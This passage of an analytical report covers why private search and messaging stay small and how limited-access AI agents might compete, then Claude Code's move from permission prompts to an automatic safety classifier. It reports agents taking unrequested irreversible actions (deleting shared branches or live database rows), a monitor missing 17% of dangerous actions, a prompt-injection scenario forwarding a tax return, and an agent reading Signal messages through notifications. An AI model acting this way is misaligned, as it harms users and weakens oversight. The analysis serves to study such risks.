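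Private search has been enough to sustain a business. Asay (2021) reports in *How DuckDuckGo makes money selling search, not privacy* that DuckDuckGo had been profitable since 2014 and took in more than $100 million in 2020. But its share of US searches was only 1.74% in April 2026, according to StatCounter figures in EMARKETER's *DuckDuckGo rides anti-AI backlash as Google Search shifts toward genAI*.

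DuckDuckGo's user numbers look more impressive than its share of searches. Its *Digital Services Act Information* estimates that 22.2 million people in the European Union, about one resident in twenty, used the search engine each month in the first half of 2026, up from 13.8 million in early 2023. But someone who uses DuckDuckGo for one sensitive search a month and Google for the rest counts as a user while adding almost nothing to DuckDuckGo's share of searches.

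Two former Google employees, Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan, founded Neeva in 2019 to offer search without ads or tracking. It opened in the United States in June 2021, charging $4.95 a month, and added a free version the following year, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*. The company later reported more than 600,000 users, but Mezha notes that the vast majority were on the free plan. In May 2023, the founders announced that they were closing the service.

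In their announcement, Neeva's founders wrote that persuading people to pay was easier than persuading them to try a new search engine. They blamed the steps needed to change a browser's default and the difficulty of explaining how a search engine differs from a browser. They also mentioned the economic climate and the cost of building a search engine with 50 people.

The founders had an interest in blaming distribution rather than their product, and payment appears to have been a serious problem too. A subscriber who paid monthly brought in $59.40 a year. If a tenth of the 600,000 users had paid, which is probably generous, Neeva would have earned about $3.6 million a year, or $71,000 per employee, before computing costs. To match DuckDuckGo's 2020 revenue, it would have needed about 1.7 million subscribers, nearly three times its total users.

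DuckDuckGo, which is free, built a larger business than Neeva. This fits the pattern among Android apps, where charging anything drove away most of the audience. But DuckDuckGo also had a 13-year head start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price. It does show that being free isn't enough to make private search popular.

### Paying people to try another search engine

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on why so few people leave Google. In the spring of 2024, American desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded which search engines they used, and 1,461 of them kept it for the full two months. The rival engine was Microsoft's Bing, which makes no special promise of privacy, but the result is still relevant to DuckDuckGo, which has long taken most of its ordinary web links from Bing.

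The researchers randomly assigned Google users to several groups. One group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. Another was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default. A third was offered $10 to use Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back.

| What Google users were offered | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share a month or more later |
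|---|---|---|
| A choice of default, without payment | No payment | 2.5% |
| Payment for two weeks on Bing, then a choice | 60% | 22% |
| Payment for two days on Bing, with no reminder | 73% | 40% |

When asked to choose, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing. But of those who accepted $10 to switch for two weeks, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. Both groups made the same unpaid choice with the same help, so the difference must come from having used Bing. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Only 5% said they had always wanted to switch.

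The two-day group shows the effect of inattention. Many of its members kept using Bing for weeks, although they were free to return to Google. When the researchers asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

A $1 payment raised Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, so many Google users were close to indifferent between the two. But a $25 payment raised it only to 74%, and about a quarter of searches stayed with Google.

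### Habit, inattention and quality

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of how people choose a search engine. For users of Google's browser Chrome, where Google is the default, Bing's share is

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(perceived advantage of Bing − switching cost)

Here φ is the share of people who never think about their search engine, an estimated 34%. S is the share of attentive people who would choose Bing, given how good they think it is and how much trouble it is to switch. The estimated switching cost is less than half a cent, so the effort of changing a setting doesn't explain why most people stay on Google.

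The model can then estimate how many of every 1,000 Chrome users would use Bing if particular obstacles disappeared:

| Simulated conditions | Bing users per 1,000 Chrome users |
|---|---|
| Today's conditions | 13 |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 27 |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is, but many don't pay attention | 118 |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is and makes an active choice | 180 |

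Correcting people's beliefs about Bing thus gets far more of them to switch from Google than making them choose a search engine does. The two changes reinforce each other, because users will switch only if they think about the default and don't underestimate Bing.

Even with both changes, 820 of the 1,000 would use Google, so most people seem to prefer it for reasons other than ignorance or inertia. Across the US desktop market, including Microsoft's Edge browser, removing every obstacle in the model would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

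The experiment can't cleanly separate habit from quality. People may have stayed with Bing because they discovered it was good, or because two weeks of practice made it feel familiar. Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions of market share hardly changed when they assumed the cause was habit.

The researchers also tested the effect of result quality by secretly reversing the order of Bing's links for some participants, which put the best ones at the bottom of the page. People rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points, so quality may matter more than the 3.4-point estimate suggests.

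The participants were paid survey-takers, who may respond more to small payments than other people do. The experiment also covered only desktop computers. Kandula (2026) notes in *Competition by Design* that most searches take place on phones, where switching may be harder.

### What choice screens have achieved

A *choice screen* makes users pick a product instead of receiving a preset one. Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that a choice screen in Chrome would lower Google's share of the US desktop market by only 1.3 percentage points. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that changes to Google's default position on Android phones reduced its share by less than one point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey.

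Europe and Russia both based their remedies on a choice screen, according to VoxEU, so the type of remedy alone cannot explain the difference. Decarolis and colleagues point to the screen's design details, the number of users it reached and local market conditions. One important condition was probably that Russians already knew Yandex, a large domestic search engine. Europeans had no equally familiar alternative to Google, and the American experiment suggests that people rarely choose a search engine they haven't used.

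Results for browsers look much better at first. The EU's Digital Markets Act required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. After 15 months, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens, according to a study summarised in Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026). Firefox advertises its privacy protections, so the increase is encouraging for products that take less data.

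However, the browser figures measure growth relative to Firefox's starting point, while the search figures measure percentage points of the whole market. If 1% of iPhone users had used Firefox before, a 113% increase would bring it to just over 2%. That would be a large gain for Firefox but would barely affect the preinstalled browser. A choice screen can therefore help a small private product grow substantially without breaking up a monopoly.

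DuckDuckGo's European user numbers are consistent with a modest benefit of this kind. Its estimated monthly users grew by 1.4 million between February and December 2023. The Digital Markets Act's main obligations took effect in March 2024, and DuckDuckGo gained 3.6 million users that year and another 3.6 million the next. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than a million, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Growth stopped in the first half of 2026.

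Allcott and colleagues simulated two stronger remedies. Making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they dislike and make users worse off on average by the equivalent of $73 a year. If browsers instead started with Bing and showed a choice screen after two weeks, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be no worse off on average. People would have tried Bing before choosing, and the screen would remind those who preferred Google to switch back.

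### The US case against Google

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In its remedies opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2, 2025), the court required Google to share some search data with competitors but did not order it to sell Chrome or show choice screens. Such data sharing has almost no effect in simulations by Allcott and colleagues.

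The remedies bar Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, so a phone maker that installs Gemini can also offer a rival assistant. But Google may still pay to have its products installed or set as defaults, and the remedies don't limit how much of a user's data an assistant can access.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). A group of states has asked for a ban on payments for default positions on phones. They argue that without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google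 wants the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it won by competing on merit. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the courts have let Google keep the means it used to break the law. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The experiment partly supports this criticism, since it suggests that the default matters mainly because it keeps people from trying a rival. It also suggests that a ban on payments could leave many users worse off if another company bought the default instead.

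### Why private search stays small

Private search could have a small share because few people want it, because its results are worse, or because people never come across it. The experiment best supports a combination of real preference for Google and lack of exposure to its rivals. Most people still preferred Google when the researchers removed every obstacle in their model, but those who had tried Bing were many times more likely to choose Bing.

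If removing the same obstacles raised DuckDuckGo's US share by the same proportion as Bing's, DuckDuckGo would go from 1.74% to about 3.8%. It might gain more, because fewer people have tried it than Bing. Still, better distribution alone would probably not make private search a mass-market product.

The relevance of an engine's links seems to matter less than people's general impression of the engine. Relevance may still matter indirectly, because the companies that sell default positions care about quality and revenue. Microsoft and DuckDuckGo both bid for those positions and failed. The court found that Google's partners kept choosing it partly because it offered the best prospect of earning money from searches, according to Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*. An engine without user profiles may earn less from each search, which would leave it with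 less to offer a phone maker.

The experiment provides little evidence about demand for privacy, because Bing isn't a private search engine. But its privacy ratings are discouraging. Before trying Bing, Google users rated Google better on privacy and almost everything else. After two weeks with Bing, they rated Bing's privacy more favourably, although using a search engine reveals almost nothing about how the company handles data. They seem to have judged privacy by how much they liked the product. A company that collects less data may therefore get little credit for it from people who have never used its product.

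DuckDuckGo's recent growth in the United States also came from something users could see. In May 2026, after Google announced that AI tools would replace its traditional list of links, DuckDuckGo's US app installations rose by an average of 18% week over week, according to The Next Web's *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* (2026). Traffic to its AI-free search page rose by 23%. Many of the new users apparently wanted to avoid AI rather than tracking.

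### A limited-access agent against a preinstalled one

A limited-access agent will often have to compete with a broad-access agent that came with the phone. Letting users change the default will not help much if they have never used the alternative, and a choice screen during the phone's setup appears before they have had a chance to try it.

Neeva initially charged people to use its search engine, but Allcott and colleagues had to pay people $10 each to use Bing. A third of them stayed, so each user who kept Bing cost about $30. An agent company could recover that in six months from a $5 monthly subscription, but only if people who stay with a free product would also pay for it, which the experiment didn't test. A free trial on real tasks, or a free basic version, looks like a safer way to start.

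A trial can correct only some mistaken beliefs. Someone who assumes that an agent needs the inbox to book a flight will learn otherwise after a few bookings, which lowers u, the value they expect to lose. They will not see b, the losses the agent prevented, because they can't observe a leak that didn't happen. A trial should therefore help most where the limited agent does nearly the same job as one with more access. If people want an agent to manage their inbox, two weeks with one that can't read it will only confirm that they need one that can.

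Advertising, which funds DuckDuckGo, would keep the agent free without requiring a profile of the user. A request for a flight to Rome is enough to select an airline's offer to show. But an agent acts for its user, who may reasonably worry that it will book the sponsored flight instead of the best one. Zou's survey also suggests that people would pay to avoid sponsored answers.

Regulators could adapt the delayed choice screen to agents. A new phone would start with a limited-access agent, and after two weeks the user would choose whether to keep it or switch to one with more access. By then, users would know which tasks the limited agent could handle, and those who needed more would get a reminder to switch. The simulated harm from forcing Bing on everyone is a reason to keep that later choice, especially for people who rely on an assistant to read their messages aloud or manage their appointments.

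## Private messaging and phones: Signal, WhatsApp and Blackphone

Private search engines had to earn their money from advertisers or subscribers. Makers of private messaging apps and phones have tried other ways to pay for privacy. Donors support Signal, WhatsApp paid to add encryption to its free service, and the makers of Blackphone charged a high price for a private phone.

Signal and WhatsApp use *end-to-end encryption*. The sender's device scrambles each message with keys that only the people in the conversation hold, so the company that carries the message cannot read it.

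### Signal: free to users, paid for by donors

A non-profit foundation runs Signal, which carries no ads. Signal collects no statistics on how people use the app, and its publications give the number of users only as "many millions". Whittaker and Lund (2023), in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, reported that Signal's servers answered about 100,000 requests a second and that around 50 people worked on Signal full-time.

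Signal's estimated yearly cost was about $14 million for infrastructure and $19 million for staff. The largest infrastructure expense was $6 million for the texts and calls that verify new users' phone numbers, more than servers and bandwidth combined. Protecting privacy also costs money. Signal lets people find friends who use the app without showing Signal their address books, and at one point this took nearly 600 servers and more than $2 million a year. Engineers later reduced the number of servers to about ten.

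ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* collects the foundation's tax filings:

| Year | Expenses | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.5 million | $17.6 million |
| 2020 | $21.3 million | $13.7 million |
| 2021 | $33.1 million | $9.9 million |
| 2022 | $30.5 million | $23.4 million |
| 2023 | $35.8 million | $22.7 million |

Over these five years, contributions covered 65% of expenses. Much of the early money was a loan from Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, and the foundation still had liabilities of $34.1 million at the end of 2023. It also earned $10.3 million from services that year. In 2024 it took in about $29.4 million and spent nearly $38 million, according to Think Insights. Signal wants small donors to eventually cover almost all of its costs, but they don't yet.

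Growth makes it harder for Signal to run on donations. In January 2021, WhatsApp changed its terms of service and, in Whittaker and Lund's words, "millions upon millions" of people switched to Signal. Signal's expenses rose by almost $12 million that year, while contributions fell by almost $4 million. The filings don't separate the cost of serving the new users from other spending, but a subscription business would have collected a fee from each of them.

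Of the terms in the buyer's condition, price best explains Signal's survival. For most users p is zero, and the people who care most pay for everyone else. If Signal had 50 million users (an invented figure), its 2023 budget would be 72 cents per user, and one $5 donation would cover about seven people. A compulsory fee would drive away people who value privacy at only a few cents, while donations can still raise money from committed people like those in the follow-up to the Pittsburgh gift-card experiment.

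An agent company would struggle to copy this, because every task uses computing power. If an average user's tasks cost $2 a month, 50 million users would cost $1.2 billion a year.

In September 2026, Signal was testing an option on Android that let people pay $3 to sign up without giving a phone number (Rudra, 2026, *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number*). This resembles the phone-number choice in the Berlin cinema experiment, except that Signal's customers have already chosen a private product.

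Signal also makes its protection visible in an unusual way, by publishing legal demands for user data along with its answers. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) reports that an October 2026 subpoena named four phone numbers, only one of which had an account, and that Signal could hand over only the dates the account was created and last connected. The article also covers computer-checked proofs by Google DeepMind of the encryption in one-to-one chats. Few buyers will read a proof, but anyone can understand that Signal had only two dates to give a prosecutor.

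### WhatsApp: a billion people who didn't have to choose

The largest gain in private messaging came from a product that people already used. On April 5, 2016, Acton and his co-founder Jan Koum announced in a WhatsApp post, *end-to-end encryption*, that the app now encrypted every message, call and file by default, including group chats. WhatsApp had more than a billion users, who only had to install the latest version to get this protection.

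The digital rights group EFF estimated that WhatsApp's adoption of encryption gave hundreds of millions of people their first encrypted conversations. Few of them had asked for it. Meyer (2016) observes in *Why WhatsApp's Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event* that few "normal" people wanted heavy protection for their messages before Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about state surveillance.

The buyer's condition, b > u + f + p, explains how this could happen without much demand. WhatsApp users kept their contacts, groups and features, so u was zero. The app added no prompts they had to answer, so f was zero, and Koum had already said that the service would be free, so p was zero too. Even a benefit that users barely noticed was therefore enough. Lost usefulness was the deciding term, because people who switched to a free rival with equally good encryption would still have lost touch with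 friends who stayed on WhatsApp.

*WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) describes a year of work to bring Signal's encryption to WhatsApp on seven kinds of phone. (moxie0 is the user name of Moxie Marlinspike, who led Signal at the time.) Users could choose to compare a 60-digit code with a friend to check that nobody was intercepting their chat. Once an app had recognised that a contact's phone could use encryption, it refused to send that contact unencrypted messages, so an attacker could not switch the protection off. Google Messages uses Signal's technology too. Signal has therefore improved privacy for far more people than have installed its app, and a small maker of limited-access agents might likewise have most of its influence through designs that larger companies copy.

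When it encrypted messages, WhatsApp gave up the chance to profit from reading them. Whittaker and Lund believe this loss of income is one reason commercial companies have been slow to adopt strong encryption. But WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, had plenty of advertising income elsewhere, and encryption hides only what people write. A messaging company can still see who talks to whom, though Signal has designed its system to keep that information from itself.

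The maker of a dominant agent could copy only part of what WhatsApp did. Encryption took nothing away from the people in a conversation, whereas an agent becomes less useful when it loses access. The maker could silently remove access that most tasks never use, but removing all the risky access would leave users less content than WhatsApp's were.

### Blackphone: a premium price for a private phone

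Silent Circle, which sold encrypted calling, and the Spanish phone maker Geeksphone launched the Blackphone in 2014 for $629. It ran a modified version of Android that let owners withdraw individual permissions from each app. Google's Nexus 5, which had a sharper screen, had gone on sale a few months earlier for $349. Blackphone buyers therefore paid about $280 more, part of which covered a calling subscription. A successor cost $799 in 2015.

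Sales fell far short of expectations. The Latin American carrier América Móvil had agreed to take 100,000 phones but accepted about 6,000, according to court filings that became public in 2016, when the former partners were suing each other. Silent Circle later gave up making phones and went back to selling software.

Price hurt Blackphone the most. Spread over two years, $280 is $140 a year, nearly five times the $30 benefit in the flight-booking example. The first model was also less useful because it came without Google's app store. The second model included the store, but by then Google was adding controls for individual permissions to ordinary Android phones, so people could get one of Blackphone's main attractions without paying extra. Customers with valuable secrets could still justify the price, but there were too few of them to support a phone.

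### Why friends matter less to an agent

Messaging has strong *network effects*, meaning a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Two people can talk on Signal only if both have it. If a random share q of the population has installed an app, a share q² of pairs can use it together, which is one pair in 400 at 5% adoption and one in four at 50%. The true shares are higher because friends are more alike than random pairs, and a family or a football team can switch together. A newcomer still has to win over groups, while WhatsApp only had to update its software.

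An agent that books flights doesn't have this problem, because the airline's website works the same whichever agent the traveller's friends use. One person can switch alone and get the full benefit the same day. Signal's small user base compared with WhatsApp's is therefore weak evidence against limited-access agents. The lessons about price and effortless protection still apply, since neither depends on what a person's friends have installed.

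Network effects would return if agents mostly dealt with other agents, for example to agree on a date for dinner, and if each company's agents worked best with agents from the same company.

### Assistants that hide data from their operators

Several AI services promise the same kind of privacy as private messaging apps. But a language model has to work on readable text, so an operator cannot simply relay encrypted messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation, citing Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, notes that agents connected to a cloud service typically need to read data to process it. The services differ in how they keep the readable text from the company running the server.

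Lumo is a chatbot that the Swiss email company Proton launched in July 2025. Proton promised to keep no logs of conversations and to encrypt saved chats so that only the user could open them. Proton's servers still handle readable text while the model generates an answer, so users have to trust the company then. At launch, Lumo ran on openly available models, which were weaker than the best commercial ones. The basic version was free and the full version cost $12.99 a month.

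*Confer*, which Marlinspike introduced in December 2025, tries to remove the need for that trust. The user's device encrypts each prompt so that only a *trusted execution environment* can decrypt it. This is a sealed area of a processor that the server's owner cannot inspect. Before sending anything, the device checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running inside. Free users could send 20 messages a day, and unlimited use cost $35 a month.

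Lumo's subscription was cheaper than the $20 that OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus, but its users gave up some quality, so their sacrifice was mainly in u. Confer's subscribers instead paid a premium of $15 a month. The average user in Zou's survey valued freedom from both human review and training at a similar $14.17, although stated values tend to be too high. Asking prices also don't show how many people pay them.

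Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* follows WhatsApp's approach instead. When a request is too demanding for the phone, the phone encrypts it for Apple servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple's staff cannot see it. Customers pay nothing extra and change no settings. Private Cloud Compute handles complex requests for Siri AI, the assistant released with iOS 27 in autumn 2026.

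As of early November 2026, Siri AI required an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and Apple did not offer it on iPhones in the European Union or mainland China, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Even so, the setting makes this kind of protection available to far more people than a $35 subscription is likely to reach.

These designs restrict what the operator can see, but a limited-access agent needs least privilege, which restricts what the agent itself can reach. If an assistant runs inside a perfectly sealed server but can read and send its user's email, a prompt injection could still make it forward the user's tax return without the operator seeing anything. A booking agent with one reservation tool and a single-use payment token has the opposite weakness. Its operator may learn where the user is flying, but no attacker can use it to read the inbox. A buyer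 could want both protections but can't tell from the label "private" which one a product has.

### Whittaker's warning

Whittaker argues that agents with access to the whole device can undo the protection Signal provides. CyberInsider's *Signal President Warns AI Agents Are Making Encryption Irrelevant* reports from an interview at Davos that the encryption still works, but that an agent inside the operating system can get around it by reading messages once they appear on the screen.

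In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (November 20, 2026), Whittaker called the agents that Apple and Google are building into phones "an existential threat to Signal". These agents capture what is on the screen and send it to a database or server that Signal doesn't control, which exposes everyone in the conversation, including people who have no agent. Signal responded by blocking screenshots on iOS 27. On Android, it blocks them whenever it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Whittaker admits that this protection is incomplete because an agent might find the same messages in the phone's files. Signal could not offer the block on Macs.

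The block also has a drawback for users, who must turn it off to save an address from a chat, which exposes their contacts' messages to the agent. Signal would prefer a separate control. Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers exclude their apps from AI access without breaking other features, and to document what their agents read and where they send it. Whittaker considers Private Cloud Compute and similar systems inadequate because the company that runs the system still decides how much privacy to guarantee.

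Events that week supported part of the argument. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained about Muse, the company's new agent. One of them received a reminder to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, according to Ma's *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (2026). In tests carried out with help from Signal's staff, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on Android even though nobody had connected it to Signal. It did this through its access to notifications, which display a preview of each message. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

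### How the companies reply

Meta answered that these were isolated incidents and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The tests are consistent with that, but users may not understand what they are granting. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications may be thinking of delivery alerts and not of a sister's messages. Few of the Android users whom Felt and colleagues quizzed fully understood even simpler permissions. The sister also hadn't granted Muse any permissions herself.

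Apple has made more concessions. It said that a Mac software update restricted the accessibility features Muse had used to read messages on Macs, and that it had added permissions specifically for agents. In October 2026, iOS 27.2 added a setting called Excluded Apps, which stops Siri AI from reading the apps a user selects. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the setting on behalf of EFF, which had campaigned for such a control even if it meant losing some features. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, reports that Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's announcement. Whittaker, however, writes that Google and Apple are both talking to Signal.

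"Existential threat" seems too strong for now. Signal still protects messages in transit, and the October subpoena would have produced the same two dates whatever agents its users had installed. Messages are at risk on phones with a broad-access agent, and the danger grows with the number of such phones. Companies that build these agents can reasonably say that many people want help with their messages. A blind person may want an assistant to read them aloud, and the recipient of a message is normally free to show it to someone else.

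Apple and Signal disagree mostly about who sets the default. With Excluded Apps, Siri AI can read an app until the user excludes it. Apple's old opt-out from ad tracking worked the same way, and most people didn't use it. If developers could exclude their own apps, nearly all Signal users would be protected from the start, and those who wanted an assistant to read their chats could turn the exclusion off. But a shop or an airline could use the same power to block agents that help customers compare prices. Letting developers set the exclusion and users reverse it would protect private messages by default while leaving the final decision to users.

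## Claude Code: from asking permission to automatic checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked its user by default before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic has since replaced most of those questions with an automatic check and published figures on how users responded to both. Many of the figures come from real work rather than surveys or simulations, but Anthropic published them to defend its own decision.

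### How the default changed

A command is a line of text that makes a computer run a program. One command can do anything from listing files to deleting a company's database, so asking permission first is a sensible precaution. But as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, asking also meant nobody could give the agent a large task and walk away.

Users could avoid most permission prompts by running Claude Code in a sandbox, or all of them by using the "dangerously skip permissions" setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users had to configure each new capability and any task that needed the network broke the isolation. Skipping permissions required no maintenance but gave no protection.

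In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It was first a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless someone had already set a different default. After a slower rollout to enterprise customers, it is now the default on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, a US law on health information, still start with manual approval.

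Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team customers for the extra computing the check requires, so the price difference p in the buyer's condition is zero for them.

### How the automatic check works

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets through most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, called a *classifier*.

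The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's explanation of why the action is safe, so that explanation can't affect its decision. The first of its two stages makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and the second checks whatever the first flagged more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

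The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and Claude set out to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

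When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automatic checking resumes once the user approves the action.

In March, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action themselves.

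### How carefully people reviewed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that few users review permission prompts carefully. Users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

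Most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful reader would approve too, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Rejecting a plan isn't necessarily a safety decision, since the user may just prefer a different approach. But a plan appears once and describes the whole task, while a prompt shows one technical step among dozens. The 39% figure suggests that users will stop an agent when asked about something they want to decide.

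The bypassed sessions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic advised people to skip permissions only in isolated environments, and some of these sessions probably ran in one. Those users would have let the agent act without asking but restricted what it could reach. Anthropic's figures don't show how many did so.

An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on a coding task. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

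Human reviewers caught only six commands that the check missed. Together, the reviewers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The experiment also measured *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many prompts. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

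The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing valuable could be lost in a test environment. But knowing that they were being evaluated, though not what for, could have made them more careful. The result is strong evidence that prompts can fail badly, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own code.

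### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

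These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the comparison could come out differently across all sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because an agent working alone does more per session, then 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, compared with 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher rate if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the two flagging rates. People also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

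Anthropic's claim about output has the same problem. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. People who expected to benefit were probably the first to turn it on, and developers with many routine tasks would like auto mode and also produce more pull requests. Part of the 25% may be a real gain, since waiting for approval takes time, but the figure can't show how much a typical user would gain.

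For routine work, the evidence supports replacing habitual clicks on permission prompts with an automatic check. It doesn't show that the check is better than a careful expert, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Experience and trust

Users were already approving fewer actions by hand before auto mode existed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic analysis in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

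Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users are therefore supervising differently, not just losing interest, but they may step in too late to prevent a deletion.

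The rise may have happened because individual users came to trust the agent more, or because people who dislike giving it so much freedom stopped using it long before their 750th session. Either explanation is a problem for a product that depends on permission prompts, because its most frequent users will be the least willing to read them.

### What developers say they would refuse

Developers describe firmer limits than these figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

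| Type of access | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights over the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the first two rows, because an agent can expose a confidential file just by reading it. Developers seem to think reading is safe unless they are told what data the agent would read.

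By default, Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent to read a project's ".env" file, which often holds passwords and access keys, and to send a key to the service it belongs to. Many programs won't run without those keys. A developer who would answer "never" in a survey could therefore be granting access to sensitive data every day without being asked. Salerno and colleagues asked people about their choices but didn't observe their agents, so nobody knows how many respondents break their own rule.

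Developers also seem to overstate how careful they are, judging by the testers' results. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypassed permissions altogether, complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

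Salerno and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about agents, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey also measured what people say rather than what they do. Still, its results and Anthropic's data need not contradict each other. Someone can sincerely object to an agent reading confidential files and still click "approve" on the two-hundredth prompt of the day, so Salerno and colleagues warn companies against treating repeated approval as proof of what a user wants.

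### Why "ask me first" protects so little

Letting people set rules in advance is one way to reduce permission prompts. In the simulated day with 113 participants, Yan also compared how often each arrangement stopped the agent from going beyond the user's request.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Time spent | Excessive actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
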